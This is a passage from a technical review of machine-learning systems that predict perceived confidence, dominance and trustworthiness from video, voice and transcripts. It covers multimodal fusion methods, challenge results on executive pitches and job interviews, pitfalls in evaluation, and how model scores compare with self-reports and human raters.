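The organisers trained a separate model for each trait because this worked better than one model for all sixteen. Training adjusts each model's weights to reduce the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. To save computing time, the organisers chose settings such as the number of layers and the size of the summary for one trait and reused them for the other fifteen. Settings that suit dominance may not suit sincerity, so the baseline probably understates how well these features can predict some traits.

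### Early and late fusion

The system now has several predictions for the same clip, some from the face and some from the voice. Fusion combines the modalities and can happen at different points.

In early fusion, engineers join the face and voice features and feed them to one model, which can then learn combinations such as a smile during bad news. But joining several embeddings gives the model thousands of numbers per clip, and with a few dozen clips it can easily find combinations that fit by chance. The face and voice features also have to line up in time.

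In late fusion, each channel has its own model, and the system combines only their predictions. This suits small datasets, but it can't capture how cues from different channels interact. If the weights are fixed, a smile adds the same amount to the final score whatever the tone of voice. For each trait, the MuSe baseline combines the predictions of the best voice model and the best face model, weighting each by its performance on the development set.

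*Feature-wise Optimization and Performance-weighted Multimodal Fusion for Social Perception Recognition* (2024), which uses the same dataset, extends the method to all six sets of features. Let $r_i$ be the correlation between model $i$'s predictions and the labels on the development set. The method drops any model with a negative correlation and gives the others weights that sum to 1. It then rescales each model's predictions $p_i$ so that the lowest in the set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

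$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}, \qquad \tilde p_i = \frac{p_i - p_i^{\min}}{p_i^{\max} - p_i^{\min}}, \qquad \hat p = \sum_i w_i\,\tilde p_i$$

Here is an invented example for the executive's dominance, with three models:

| Model | $r_i$ | Weight | Prediction | Lowest and highest prediction in the set | Rescaled prediction | Weight × rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face embedding | .40 | .50 | .60 | .40 and .65 | .80 | .40 |
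| Speech embedding | .30 | .375 | .52 | .50 and .54 | .50 | .19 |
| Acoustic features | .10 | .125 | .30 | .20 and .60 | .25 | .03 |

The fused score is about .62. Without rescaling, it would be .5 × .60 + .375 × .52 + .125 × .30, or about .53. Rescaling helps because the speech model scores every executive between .50 and .54, a range so narrow that the raw scores would hardly affect the ranking, despite their weight of .375.

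Rescaling makes the executive's fused score of .62 depend on which other clips are in the set. If someone adds a clip that the face model scores at .90, his rescaled face prediction falls from .80 to .40 and his fused score from .62 to .42, although his own clip hasn't changed. A competition scored by correlation doesn't penalise this, but an employer who compared such scores across two batches of applicants could easily be misled.

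The reliability of the fusion weights also depends on the development set, which has 58 clips. Fusing all six models beat fusing the best two or four on that set, but the weights came from the same clips. On the test set, the best fused system reached a correlation of only about .09 for confidence, while a single model reached .33.

### Fusion inside the network

In a third approach, the channels influence one another while the network is still processing the clip. Liang, Liu and colleagues built such a network in *Multimodal Language Analysis with Recurrent Multistage Fusion* (2018) and tested it on sentiment, emotion and speaker traits, including confidence and being "trusting" in 903 of the POM film reviews.

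They first line up the face and voice features with the words, using software that finds when the speaker said each one. Three recurrent networks then keep running summaries of the words, the face and the voice. At each word the system joins the three summaries into one long list, $h$, and goes through several rounds of two operations:

1. A "highlight" operation gives every number in the list a weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and they depend on the weights from earlier rounds.
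2. A "fuse" operation merges the weighted list with the results of the earlier rounds.

In symbols, round $k$ computes a raw value $u_j$ for each number in the list, turns these values into weights and multiplies:

$$a^{[k]}_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_d e^{u_d}}, \qquad \tilde h^{[k]}_j = a^{[k]}_j\,h_j$$

Finally, the system condenses all the rounds into one list and feeds it back into the three recurrent networks before the next word. Facial movements during one word can therefore change how the network processes the voice during the next.

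Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a speaker who says something neutral while frowning. The first round combines the words and the frown into a mildly negative result. The second adds the loud voice, which works as emphasis and makes the result strongly negative. The third adds a shrug and drawn-out syllables, which bring the result closer to disappointment. With fixed-weight late fusion, by contrast, the loud voice would push the score in the same direction whether the speaker was frowning or smiling. The example is idealised, and a trained network's rounds needn't correspond to steps a person would recognise.

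### Passing the transcript to a language model

Much of the newer work uses recorded job interviews. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 646 people who applied by video for a fictitious management traineeship. Each person answered six questions, with one attempt and one or two minutes for each. Four of the questions each target one HEXACO trait: honesty-humility, extraversion, agreeableness or conscientiousness. For extraversion, applicants describe how they usually behave when they join a new team. For conscientiousness, they think of times when their workspace was disorganised and say how typical that is of them. The questions are based on trait activation theory, which holds that people show a trait when the situation gives them a reason to. Of the four traits, honesty-humility is the closest to trustworthiness.

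These interviews have been the material for a yearly competition, the AVI Challenge. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Traits Run Deep*, describe the system that won its 2025 personality track. It works like this:

1. A speech recogniser, Whisper, types out the answer.
2. The system puts a prompt in front of the transcript. The prompt describes the trait to assess and gives the applicant's gender, age, education and work experience.
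3. A large language model turns the prompt and transcript into an embedding. It writes no reply.
4. Two other networks turn the voice and the cropped face into embeddings. The voice network, Emotion2Vec, learned from emotional speech.
5. A fusion network combines the three embeddings, and 32 small networks each predict a score. The system returns their average.

The same answer gets a different embedding for each trait because of the prompt. The prompt also contains personal details, so two applicants of different ages or genders could get different scores for identical answers.

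The fusion network uses attention, a way of letting one list of numbers control how much of another gets through. The text embedding supplies the queries, $Q$, and the face or voice embedding supplies the keys, $K$, and values, $V$:

$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of each query vector, and the softmax turns the matches between queries and keys into positive weights that sum to 1. The applicant's words determine how much each part of her face and voice embeddings counts. The network then takes a weighted sum of the text-filtered voice, the text-filtered face and the text itself, and adds the original text embedding again so that the face and voice only adjust a result based on the words.

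Using text alone, with no trait-specific prompt, gave a mean squared error of about .130 on the competition's 1-to-5 scale, averaged over the four traits. Adding the prompts cut this to .107, and adding face and voice cut it to .100, a typical miss of about a third of a point. The prompts helped much more than the extra channels did, but part of their gain may be overstated because the team picked the best prompt for each trait on the same 64 validation applicants used to measure the error. Joining the three embeddings end to end, the simplest kind of early fusion, gave .207, worse than text alone.

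### One mix of channels per trait

The same research group won the personality track again in 2026. *Traits Run Deeper* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which uses one commercial model, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, to turn the text, sound and video into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. The video is not cropped to the face, so it still shows hands and posture. The text input includes a short prompt with a few trait-related ideas, such as social engagement and communication style for extraversion, instead of a full task description.

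The main change is that each trait has its own mix of channels. The team tried the possible combinations and kept whichever gave the lowest error:

- honesty-humility uses text and sound
- extraversion uses video alone
- agreeableness uses text alone
- conscientiousness uses all three.

The evidence that each trait needs its own mix is weak. The best single mix for all four traits had an average error of .263, compared with .252 for the per-trait mixes. The team chose the mixes using the same applicants it used to measure these errors, so some improvement was guaranteed. For honesty-humility, the error rose from .198 on those applicants to .308 on the official test set.

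The 2026 test error, .278, is much higher than the 2025 winner's .123, but the two measure different things. *Frozen Multimodal Embeddings for AI-Assisted Interview Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Ability* (Hung, Suen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 labels came from observers and the 2026 labels from the applicants' own questionnaires. In lens model terms, the competition switched from perception to recognition.

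Hung and colleagues' entry is simpler. They left several pretrained networks unchanged and trained only small regression models on the networks' embeddings, because 450 training applicants are too few to retune large networks safely. Using a separate model for each trait reduced the error from .319 to .287, and late fusion reduced it further to .270. However, they tuned the fusion and a final correction on the same 64 applicants for whom they reported results. In cross-validation without that correction, the error was .343.

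### Describing the face in words

Language models work on text, so some teams convert facial movements into text as well. *LLM-based Multimodal Personality Recognition via Facial Action Unit-Text Semantic Fusion* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures the action units in each frame and finds the moments when the picture changes most. GPT-4o describes in plain language the facial movements in the seven frames around each of these moments, then merges the descriptions into one summary. A smaller language model, Llama 3.1, processes the summary together with the transcript and a definition of the trait.

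This makes the visual evidence readable but keeps very little of it. The method finds about four such moments per video, or some 29 frames, which is about one second at an ordinary frame rate, from an answer that lasts a minute or more. For some videos it finds none, and the visual input is blank. When the researchers gave GPT-4o single frames instead of seven, it described movements that weren't there.

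Llama doesn't write down the score. The researchers take the 4,096 numbers that represent the end of the input in its last layer, and a single linear layer turns them into a score:

$$\hat y = Wh + b$$

Language models handle numbers as pieces of text. When a model learns to write "4.2", standard training counts "4.3" and "1.0" as equally wrong, though 4.3 is much closer. A regression layer trained on squared error avoids this problem because its penalty grows with the distance from the correct score.

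In the same study, the researchers asked Qwen3-VL, a multimodal language model, to rate the applicants with no training on the task. Its average error was 1.14, about eight times that of the full system, but its ratings had a correlation of .55 with the observers', close to the full system's .60. The model ordered the applicants fairly well but put them in the wrong place on the scale, much as a harsh or generous human rater would. A few labelled examples might be enough to correct the placement.

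### Asking a multimodal language model directly

Direct questioning needs no training data. Someone gives the model the clip, describes the trait and asks for a number. *EMMR* (Hu, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adds a preparatory stage. One model describes the emotions visible in the face, another describes those audible in the voice, and a third removes duplicates and vague remarks such as "might be nervous". The final model then receives the video, the transcript and the edited descriptions, with instructions to act as a psychologist, look for evidence of the trait and give a score from 1.0 to 5.0 with reasons.

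The written reasons make the score easier to question than a bare number, but they don't prove that the model used them to reach the score. Such models can also miss things in the recording.

The preparatory stage can introduce its own errors. In one test, the voice model labelled about 30% of the answers as sad, though most of the applicants sounded neutral. It apparently mistook slow, low-pitched speech for sadness or contempt. The final model's extraversion scores were much less accurate for answers labelled sad than for those labelled neutral (errors of .66 and .29). An applicant with a deep, unhurried voice could lose points for extraversion because the system misjudged their mood. Hu and colleagues used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and larger models may make this mistake less often.

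### Why many of these systems treat the words as the main channel

When Hu and colleagues removed the transcript, their error on the AVI interviews rose from .15 to .57. Zhang, Shan and colleagues saw their error rise from .14 to .25 without the words, but only to .16 without the facial descriptions. The most obvious explanation is that the interview questions resemble questionnaire items. When an applicant says how typical a messy desk is of her, for example, a language model only has to understand her answer, and her face gives it much less information.

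These removal tests exaggerate the gap, however, because both systems use a language model that relies on the transcript to interpret the other inputs, so removing the transcript damages the whole system. A fairer test trains a separate model on each channel. In *Traits Run Deep*, text still had a much lower error, at .107 against about .19 for the best voice network and .20 for the best face network, but the paper used a large language model for text and smaller networks for the other channels. When the 2026 system used the same embedding model for all three channels, the errors were .265 for text, .266 for sound and .281 for video. The labels had also changed from observers' ratings to self-reports, so it is unclear which of the two changes narrowed the gap.

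An audio recording contains every word the applicant says, and a network that has learned to connect speech with text can pick up some of them. A good result from "audio alone" may therefore depend a lot on the wording.

All of this evidence comes from interviews with questions designed to bring out a particular trait. A chief executive pitching his company follows a prepared script and isn't asked, for example, whether he likes to take charge. The transcript may contain much less information about his dominance than an interview transcript would, and his face and voice may provide correspondingly more.

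## How closely can models match people's impressions of confidence, dominance and trust?

Models trained on strangers' impressions usually reach correlations of .2 to .45 with the strangers' average ratings of confidence, dominance and the traits nearest to trust. That is better than guessing, and on one dataset it is about as close as one more stranger's ratings would come. Researchers also report accuracies of around 0.9 for perceived personality on the ChaLearn dataset of YouTube clips, but a program that ignores the video also scores close to 0.9 on the measure they use.

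### Why an accuracy of 0.9 can mean very little

On ChaLearn, accuracy is one minus the average error. If $y_i$ is the label for clip $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $p_i$ is the model's prediction, then over $N$ clips

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - y_i|$$

Here "90% accurate" means that the predictions miss by 0.1 on average, which is a lot when most people's labels lie close together. An employer may well take it to mean that the model judges nine people in ten correctly.

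Suppose the labels for a trait average .50, follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of .15. A program that gives everyone .50 without opening the video will miss by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or .12, so its accuracy is .88. If a model's scores correlate $r$ with the labels and are on the right scale, its errors shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$:

$$A \approx 1 - 0.12\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

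| Correlation with the labels | Accuracy | Share of the guessing error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same score for everyone) | .88 | 0% |
| .3 | .89 | 5% |
| .5 | .90 | 13% |
| .7 | .91 | 29% |
| .8 | .93 | 40% |

Every accuracy in the table rounds to 0.9, although the models range from useless to very good. The score for guessing the average for everyone also depends on the spread of the labels, and would be .92 if their standard deviation were .10 instead of .15. Accuracy is fine for ranking models on the same labels, but an accuracy figure means little without this baseline beside it.

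### Film reviews

The results on the POM film reviews date from 2018, before large language models, and are best read as history.

Zadeh, Poria and colleagues (2018), in *Memory Fusion Network for Multi-view Sequential Learning*, trained their model on 600 reviews, tuned it on 100 and tested it on 203, with no speaker in more than one set. The model runs a separate recurrent network for each of the words, the voice and the picture. At every word, another component compares the three networks' current contents with those from one word earlier, picks out the numbers that matter in combination, and stores the result in a shared memory. The final prediction uses that memory and the last output of each network.

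| Label | Best earlier method (r) | Memory Fusion Network (r) | 95% interval for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | .36 | .40 | .27 to .51 |
| Credible | .36 | .37 | .24 to .48 |
| Dominant | .23 | .31 | .18 to .43 |
| Trusting | .24 | .30 | .17 to .42 |

All four results are clearly better than chance, which would give a correlation of about zero. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of .40 ranks two randomly chosen reviewers in the same order as the raters about 63% of the time. At a correlation of .30 the figure is about 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

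Liang and colleagues later tested their multistage fusion network on the same reviews and published a comparison that includes guessing. The task was to put each reviewer in the right one of seven classes for confidence:

| Method | Correct out of 203 | Share correct | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest class | 39 | 19.2% | none |
| One recurrent network fed all three channels joined together | 42 | 20.7% | .20 |
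| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 54 | 26.6% | not given |
| Memory Fusion Network | 70 | 34.5% | .40 |
| Multistage fusion network | 76 | 37.4% | .44 |

The best model is right about twice as often as guessing but still wrong more than 60% of the time. It classified six more reviews correctly than the Memory Fusion Network, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For credibility, the newer network classified more reviews correctly (37.4% against 34.5%), but its predictions correlated slightly less with the ratings (.355 against .367).

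Liang and colleagues give no results for dominance or being trusting, and Zadeh and colleagues give no guessing baseline for either label. The missing baseline matters most for "trusting". The Memory Fusion Network chose the right class 57.1% of the time for "trusting" and 34.5% for confidence, but "trusting" has five classes instead of seven, and most reviewers probably received similar ratings, so guesses would be right more often. A version of the model that used only the picture chose the right "trusting" class for 48.3% of the reviews, even though its scores correlated -.17 with the ratings. A model can therefore get nearly half the answers right without being able to tell trusting reviewers from suspicious ones.

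### Chief executives

The LMU-ELP dataset of executives pitching to investors is newer and has far fewer recordings. The organisers' baseline in *The MuSe 2024 Multimodal Sentiment Analysis Challenge* reached an average correlation of .357 over the sixteen traits on the 60 test executives. That score appears to be from the best of several training runs, with an average nearer .31.

Two of the competing teams did no better. Bijoy, Porjazovski and colleagues (2024) reached .355 by fusing several systems in *Multimodal Humor Detection and Social Perception Prediction*. They also found that training on only part of each video could help, which suggests that the useful moments are concentrated in certain parts of a video. The best entry in *Feature-wise Optimization and Performance-weighted Multimodal Fusion for Social Perception Recognition* reached .346.

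These three scores are effectively tied. With 60 speakers, a correlation of .35 for a single trait has a 95% interval of roughly .10 to .55. The average over sixteen traits is more precise, but less than it would be if the traits were independent, because all the results come from the same 60 people and raters who find someone warm also tend to find them friendly. Random scores would give a correlation above .25 or below -.25 about one time in twenty, so a trait needs a correlation above about .25 to be clearly better than chance.

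The results for the traits closest to confidence, dominance and trust vary a great deal from system to system:

| System | Mean of 16 traits, development | Mean of 16 traits, test | Confident, test | Dominant, test | Sincere, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers, best single feature set for each trait | .59 | .30 | .08 | .44 | .25 |
| Organisers, fused | .56 | .36 | not given | not given | not given |
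| Competing team, one optimised model | not given | .31 | .33 | .20 | .37 |
| Competing team, fused, standard settings | .53 | .32 | .10 | .32 | .38 |
| Competing team, fused, optimised | .58 | .31 | .13 | .25 | .26 |
| Competing team, fused, optimised, with altered copies of the training data | .56 | .35 | .09 | .24 | .46 |

The best entry did worst on confidence, with a correlation of .09, although the film-review models did better on confidence than on dominance or being trusting. One possible reason is that nearly all the executives had rehearsed looking confident, which would make the confidence labels unreliable. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since the interval for this correlation, based on 60 people, runs from about -.17 to .34.

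### Why the scores fall between development and test

Every system in that table with both a development score and a test score did much worse on the test executives than on the 58 development executives. The competing team's optimised fusion averaged .5795 on the development set and .3073 on the test set. It had the highest development score of the team's three fused systems and the lowest test score.

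The cause is mostly that the team used the development set to make choices and then to measure how good the choices were. Its fusion weights, for example, come from each model's correlation with the development labels. Suppose six models are worthless, with predictions unrelated to the ratings and to one another. On 58 clips each will still show a correlation of about .13 one way or the other, by luck. The fusion rule discards the models with negative correlations and favours the luckiest of the rest. If the predictions are on the same scale, the fused score then has a correlation with the development labels of

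$$r_{\text{fused}} = \sqrt{\sum_{r_i>0} r_i^2}$$

Fusing three models whose correlations of .10, .12 and .20 arose by chance gives a correlation of .25, and fusing six models with no predictive value would give about .20 on average. On new people, the same fusion would average zero. Models that contain real information gain less from this effect, so the fusion weights can't account for the whole fall of .27.

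Tuning probably explains much of the rest. The team searched over fifteen settings for each feature set, including the type of network, the number of layers, the learning rate and the loss function. Its earlier unoptimised models were each the best of five training runs with different random starting points. Choosing the best of many attempts favours lucky models as well as good ones. If someone tried 30 unrelated models with no predictive ability on 58 clips, the best would on average have a correlation of about .27. Real attempts resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but the team tried a lot of them.

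The organisers' results for confidence show that the features that score best on the development set can do poorly on the test set. On the development set, features from the expression-recognition network had the highest correlation, .74, and DeepSpectrum, which takes features from pictures of the sound, had the lowest, .07. On the test set, the expression features fell to .08 and DeepSpectrum rose to .36, the best of the six.

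Another possible explanation is that the executives in the test set differed from those in the other two sets. The organisers tried to prevent this by balancing the labels across the three sets and keeping each speaker in only one, but random differences between groups of about 60 remain. The team itself blames the small dataset and its division into equal thirds.

Even test scores can be slightly too high when teams may submit several sets of predictions and only the best one counts. The .346 score was the best of four.

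Cross-validation would suit such a small dataset better. Researchers train on most of the people, test on the rest, and rotate until each person has been in the test group once. They should redo all tuning in each round, using only that round's training data. Testing on all 177 executives would narrow the interval around a correlation of .35 to about .21 to .47.

*PRIMA* (2026) predicts how participants in group conversations rated one another afterwards on rapport, dominance, leadership, competence and liking. A vision-language model recognised bodily behaviours in the videos, and a simple regression predicted the ratings from those behaviours. The team used cross-validation, leaving out one recording at a time for testing. Its improved behaviour recogniser gave higher correlations than the standard one on all five ratings. However, there were only 204 ratings from 22 recordings, and the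 team treats the result as supporting evidence. The comparison also shows only that better behaviour recognition improves the predictions, not that they closely match people's impressions.

### Is agency easier to predict than communion?

The competing team concluded that agentic traits, such as dominance and confidence, are easier to predict than communal ones, such as warmth and sincerity. It based this on results from the development set, where one fused system averaged .59 for agentic traits and .54 for communal ones. But on the test set, the same system averaged .34 for agentic traits and .36 for communal ones.

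In the team's four test submissions, agentic traits scored higher twice, communal traits scored slightly higher once, and the two tied once. When the organisers' single-feature models used the best feature set for each trait, chosen on the development data, agentic traits scored higher than communal traits in development (.64 against .54) but lower on the test set (.28 against .33). There is no good evidence of a difference between the two groups of traits.

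Correlations differ more between individual traits than between the groups. Those for aggressive, arrogant, risk-taking and friendly were above .3 in all four submissions and in the organisers' single-feature results, while those for dominant ranged from .20 to .44. But all these results come from the same 60 people and the same six sets of features, so their consistency doesn't show that aggressiveness would be easy to predict in other people.

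### One channel or several

On the film reviews, combining channels helped a great deal. Zadeh and colleagues also trained versions of their model with one channel each, and a version with all three networks but no connections between them:

| Label | Words only | Voice only | Picture only | All three, unconnected | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | .22 | .09 | .15 | .26 | .40 |
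| Credible | .14 | .02 | .02 | .16 | .37 |
| Dominant | .12 | .05 | -.01 | .11 | .31 |
| Trusting | -.06 | -.07 | -.17 | .06 | .30 |

With 203 test reviews, a correlation between about -.14 and .14 is indistinguishable from zero. Only confidence was predictable from a single channel, yet the full model did well on traits that each channel alone barely predicted. Impressions may depend on combinations, such as a flattering remark in a flat voice, or the single-channel versions may have been weak. They represented each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence, and a modern language model would get much more out of a transcript. They were also made by removing most of the parts of a model designed to combine channels.

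For the executives, combining channels added only about .05 to the organisers' average score on the test set. Their fusion reached .36, compared with .26 for the expression features, the best single feature set. Part of that gain came from choosing the best voice and face models separately for each trait, since choosing a single feature set per trait, with no fusion, gives .30. The competing team's fusion of its optimised models raised the average on the development set from .44, for the best single feature set, to .58. On the test set, however, the fused system scored .307 and the team's single-model entry scored .308.

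These results also do not show which channel matters for which trait. Among the executives, dominance was the only one of the three traits for which the same features gave the best predictions on both sets. Face-recognition features predicted it best, at .75 in development and .44 on the test set. For sincerity, the emotional speech features were best in development and the facial muscle features on the test set.

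### A trait or a general impression?

A model might match people's ratings of confidence by predicting whether they liked the speaker overall. Some evidence suggests this accounts for a good part of the results.

Kathan, Amiriparian and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Speech-Based Charisma Recognition and the Impact of Integrating Auxiliary Characteristics*, predicted charisma from speech alone. Their best correlation was .43, which is high for a single channel. Their models improved when they added labels for related traits, such as enthusiastic, likeable, attractive, warm and leader-like, and again when they adapted the model to individual ways of speaking. Ratings of these traits correlate highly with ratings of charisma, so the model may have learned something close to general appeal.

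Christ and colleagues tested this more directly, using only the executives' faces and all 35 rated dimensions. They withheld the labels for one dimension at a time, used a language model to identify the dimensions closest to it in meaning, and combined the system's predictions for those. With no labels for the target trait, the average score was .14, more than half the .24 reached with full training. With a few labels, it was .16.

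These scores are concordance correlations, which are stricter than Pearson's $r$ because they also penalise predictions with the wrong average or the wrong spread. If the predictions have mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$, and the labels have $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$, then

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,\sigma_p\,\sigma_y}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_p-\mu_y)^2}$$

If a model's predictions correlate with the labels at $r = .35$ and have the right average but only half the spread, their concordance is .28. Predictions often have too little spread, because staying close to the average avoids large errors. Christ and colleagues' concordance of .24 could therefore correspond to an ordinary correlation of .3 or more, and it isn't necessarily worse than the .357 from the competition. The results varied greatly from one dimension to another, so the average is a poor guide to how well the system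 predicted trustworthiness.

### How well would another person do?

Besides the noise ceiling, a useful comparison for a model is a new human rater. If $r_1$ is the typical correlation between two raters, and the labels are averages of $k$ raters, one more rater's scores will correlate with the labels at

$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{r_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)\,r_1}{k}}}$$

For persuasiveness in the film reviews, with three raters per clip and an $r_1$ of about .24, one more stranger's ratings would correlate at about .34 with the average of the three. The Memory Fusion Network reached .38 and the multistage network .33, so both models matched the raters about as well as that stranger would have. A new panel of three strangers would have done better, at about .49. The noise ceiling is about .70, so a better model could score much higher.

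Rater agreement on the other labels is unknown. If the raters agreed on confidence about as well as on persuasiveness, the best model's .44 is better than a single stranger would do and slightly worse than a panel of three. If they agreed less on "trusting", which is likely, the .30 for that label is a better result than it looks.

The comparison for the executives assumes 24 raters per clip, which is a guess. If $r_1$ is between .10 and .20, a new stranger's ratings would correlate between .27 and .41 with the labels. The leading systems average about .35, in the middle of that range. The ceiling would be about .85 or higher, so these models are much closer to one ordinary viewer than to that ceiling.

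Newer systems have done better on recorded job interviews. Zhang, Shan and colleagues' model, for example, reached a correlation of .60. But the interview questions were written to bring out the traits, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better models rather than better questions.

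## Do the scores agree with what is known about the person?

Researchers usually check a model's scores by correlating them with personality questionnaires that applicants have filled in, or with ratings by trained observers who have watched the recordings. Neither is a perfect record of what the applicants are like. The correlations should also be compared with those for human judges, because people's judgements of strangers don't match self-reports very closely either.

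### How well strangers match self-reports

Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled results on 44,178 people rated by others, including strangers, friends and family. According to their summary of earlier research, strangers' ratings correlate with self-reports at about .30 for extraversion and slightly less for conscientiousness. For the other Big Five traits, strangers are generally accurate only in studies that clearly prompt people to show the trait.

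According to the textbook chapter *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* (W. W. Norton), a correlation of this size means that of 100 people who describe themselves as high on a trait, strangers judge 65 as high and get the other 35 wrong.

Friends judge personality better than strangers do, with correlations from .39 for agreeableness to .51 for extraversion and conscientiousness. Connelly and Ones found that closeness matters much more than the number of meetings, so a longer recording wouldn't give a stranger the advantage that an applicant's best friend has.

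They explain these differences with a model by the psychologist David Funder, in which an accurate judgement takes four steps. The person has to do something relevant to the trait, the observer has to be in a position to see it, and the observer then has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An employer may want to know whether an applicant keeps her promises, but she has no occasion to keep one in a 30-second clip, so the first step fails for both human viewers and software. Better software can improve only the last two steps.

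Some traits are easier to judge than others. Extraversion, which in this account includes being dominant, shows in outward behaviour. Emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) is harder to judge because it is mostly a matter of private feelings. Agreeableness is hard to judge because people value it so highly that they hide behaviour that suggests they lack it. By this reasoning, dominance should be among the easier traits to judge from a recording and trustworthiness among the harder ones.

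### Why a questionnaire is an imperfect yardstick

Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, expect self-reports to be better for inner traits such as emotional stability, and observers to be better for visible ones such as extraversion. This is because an applicant knows things an interviewer doesn't, such as whether she lies awake before a big meeting, but she can't see her own facial expressions and may prefer a flattering view of herself.

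People don't seem to flatter themselves much on average. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* compared self-reports with reports by people who knew the person, using data on 33,033 people, and found an average difference of only .038 standard deviations. But if half of people overrate themselves and half underrate themselves, those errors can cancel out in the average and still put people in the wrong order. Job applicants also have a reason to flatter themselves that most research volunteers lack.

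People are not always the best judges of themselves. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* unobtrusively measured people's behaviour over four days and compared it with ratings by the people themselves and by others close to them. The ratings by close others predicted daily behaviour as accurately as the self-ratings did.

If a questionnaire correlates $a_s$ with the real trait, observers' ratings correlate $a_o$ with it, and their errors are unrelated, the two will correlate

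$$r = a_s\,a_o$$

With $a_s = .8$ and $a_o = .4$, this gives a correlation of .32 with self-reports, which would understate how well the observers judged the trait.

However, the errors may well be related. An applicant who wants to seem organised can tick "always on time" on the form and then talk about her colour-coded calendar on camera. The two sources then agree because she presented herself the same way in both, and the correlation overstates the observers' accuracy.

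### Training on self-reports or on observers' ratings

Hickman and colleagues tested both kinds of label on the same recordings. They collected three samples of mock interviews, 1,073 in all, and recorded a fourth group of 99 students twice to study stability. Doctoral students or undergraduate assistants, trained for an hour or two, watched the videos and rated each person on the Big Five. Hickman and colleagues call these raters interviewers, although they only watched recordings.

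The team measured the words, the sound of the voice and the facial movements in each interview, and predicted each trait with a regression method that shrinks the weights of unhelpful cues. It redid the tuning in each round of cross-validation, which avoids the inflated development scores of the investor-pitch competition.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 324 Mechanical Turk workers | 432 students | 317 students |
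| Questions | Open prompts, such as describing a dream job | About themselves, leadership and teamwork | One for each Big Five trait |
| People with usable self-reports | 170 | 382 | 289 |
| Interviewers' ratings against self-reports (average r) | .17 | .23 | .23 |
| Models trained on self-reports, against self-reports (average r) | .06 | .11 | .19 |
| Models trained on interviewers' ratings, against those ratings (average r) | .41 | .42 | .38 |

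Models trained on interviewers' ratings correlated with those ratings at about .40, while models trained on self-reports correlated with the self-reports at only about .12. In every sample, the interviewers' ratings agreed with the self-reports more closely than the self-report models' scores did, though only slightly more closely in the third.

The models trained on self-reports also barely distinguished one trait from another. Their scores correlated .12 with the intended trait and about .08 with the others, compared with .40 and .20 for the models trained on interviewers' ratings. A "conscientiousness" score that correlates almost as strongly with extraversion as with conscientiousness has very little construct validity.

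The averages hide large differences between traits. Interviewers agreed with self-reports most on extraversion (.33) and agreeableness (.30), and least on conscientiousness (.09). The self-report models averaged .01 for conscientiousness and .21 for emotional stability. In the third sample, these models reached .31 for emotional stability and .25 for openness, somewhat above the interviewers' .20 and .16. Software may therefore pick up some signs of inner traits that interviewers miss, although with 289 people the difference could be due to chance.

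Small samples may partly explain the poor result. Hickman and colleagues cite an earlier model, trained on the Facebook posts and self-reports of nearly 70,000 people, whose scores correlated .38 with self-reports on average. That is better than their interviewers achieved, but the model used people's own posts and its training set was about 200 times as large. A few hundred interviews are probably too few for a model to learn the weak links between how people behave on camera and how they describe themselves.

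An employer who buys a system trained on interviewers' ratings can roughly estimate how well its scores agree with self-reports. If the scores correlate .40 with the ratings, the ratings correlate about .21 with self-reports, and the scores contain no information about the person beyond what the ratings reflect, then the scores will correlate about .40 × .21 = .08 with self-reports. The correlation would be higher if the software picked up mainly the accurate part of the interviewers' impressions.

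Some vendors let client companies write their own interview questions, so a model may have to score answers to questions it never saw in training. Hickman and colleagues tested this by applying each sample's models to the other samples. Models trained on interviewers' ratings still matched those ratings and distinguished between traits, though evidence for their reliability was mixed. Models trained on self-reports showed little reliability or validity. *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, concludes that the study gives some support to assessments trained on observers' reports. This is a fair summary, though the support consists mostly of agreement with other observers.

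### Questions designed to bring out a trait

In Hickman and colleagues' study, the self-report models did best where each question targeted a trait. The AVI-Personality dataset builds on this idea, and four of its six questions target a trait. The honesty-humility question asked applicants how they behave when a professional decision could affect their status or pay, and the agreeableness question asked how they react when someone annoys them. The other two questions were general, about the applicant's strengths and weaknesses and how a best friend would describe them. Zhang and colleagues recruited 793 American adults online and kept 646 after excluding people for corrupted sound, careless answers and other problems. Their answers make up 3,876 videos.

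Every applicant also filled in a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. Twelve raters with nine hours of training scored the videos, and at least three psychologists rated each applicant. The rating scale described concrete behaviour for each level so that raters would score consistently. They rated traits once from the two general answers and again from the four targeted ones.

| Trait | Reliability, general questions | Reliability, targeted questions | Agreement with self-reports, targeted questions (r) |
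|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .53 | .65 | .22 |
| Extraversion | .76 | .82 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | .64 | .69 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .71 | .75 | .41 |

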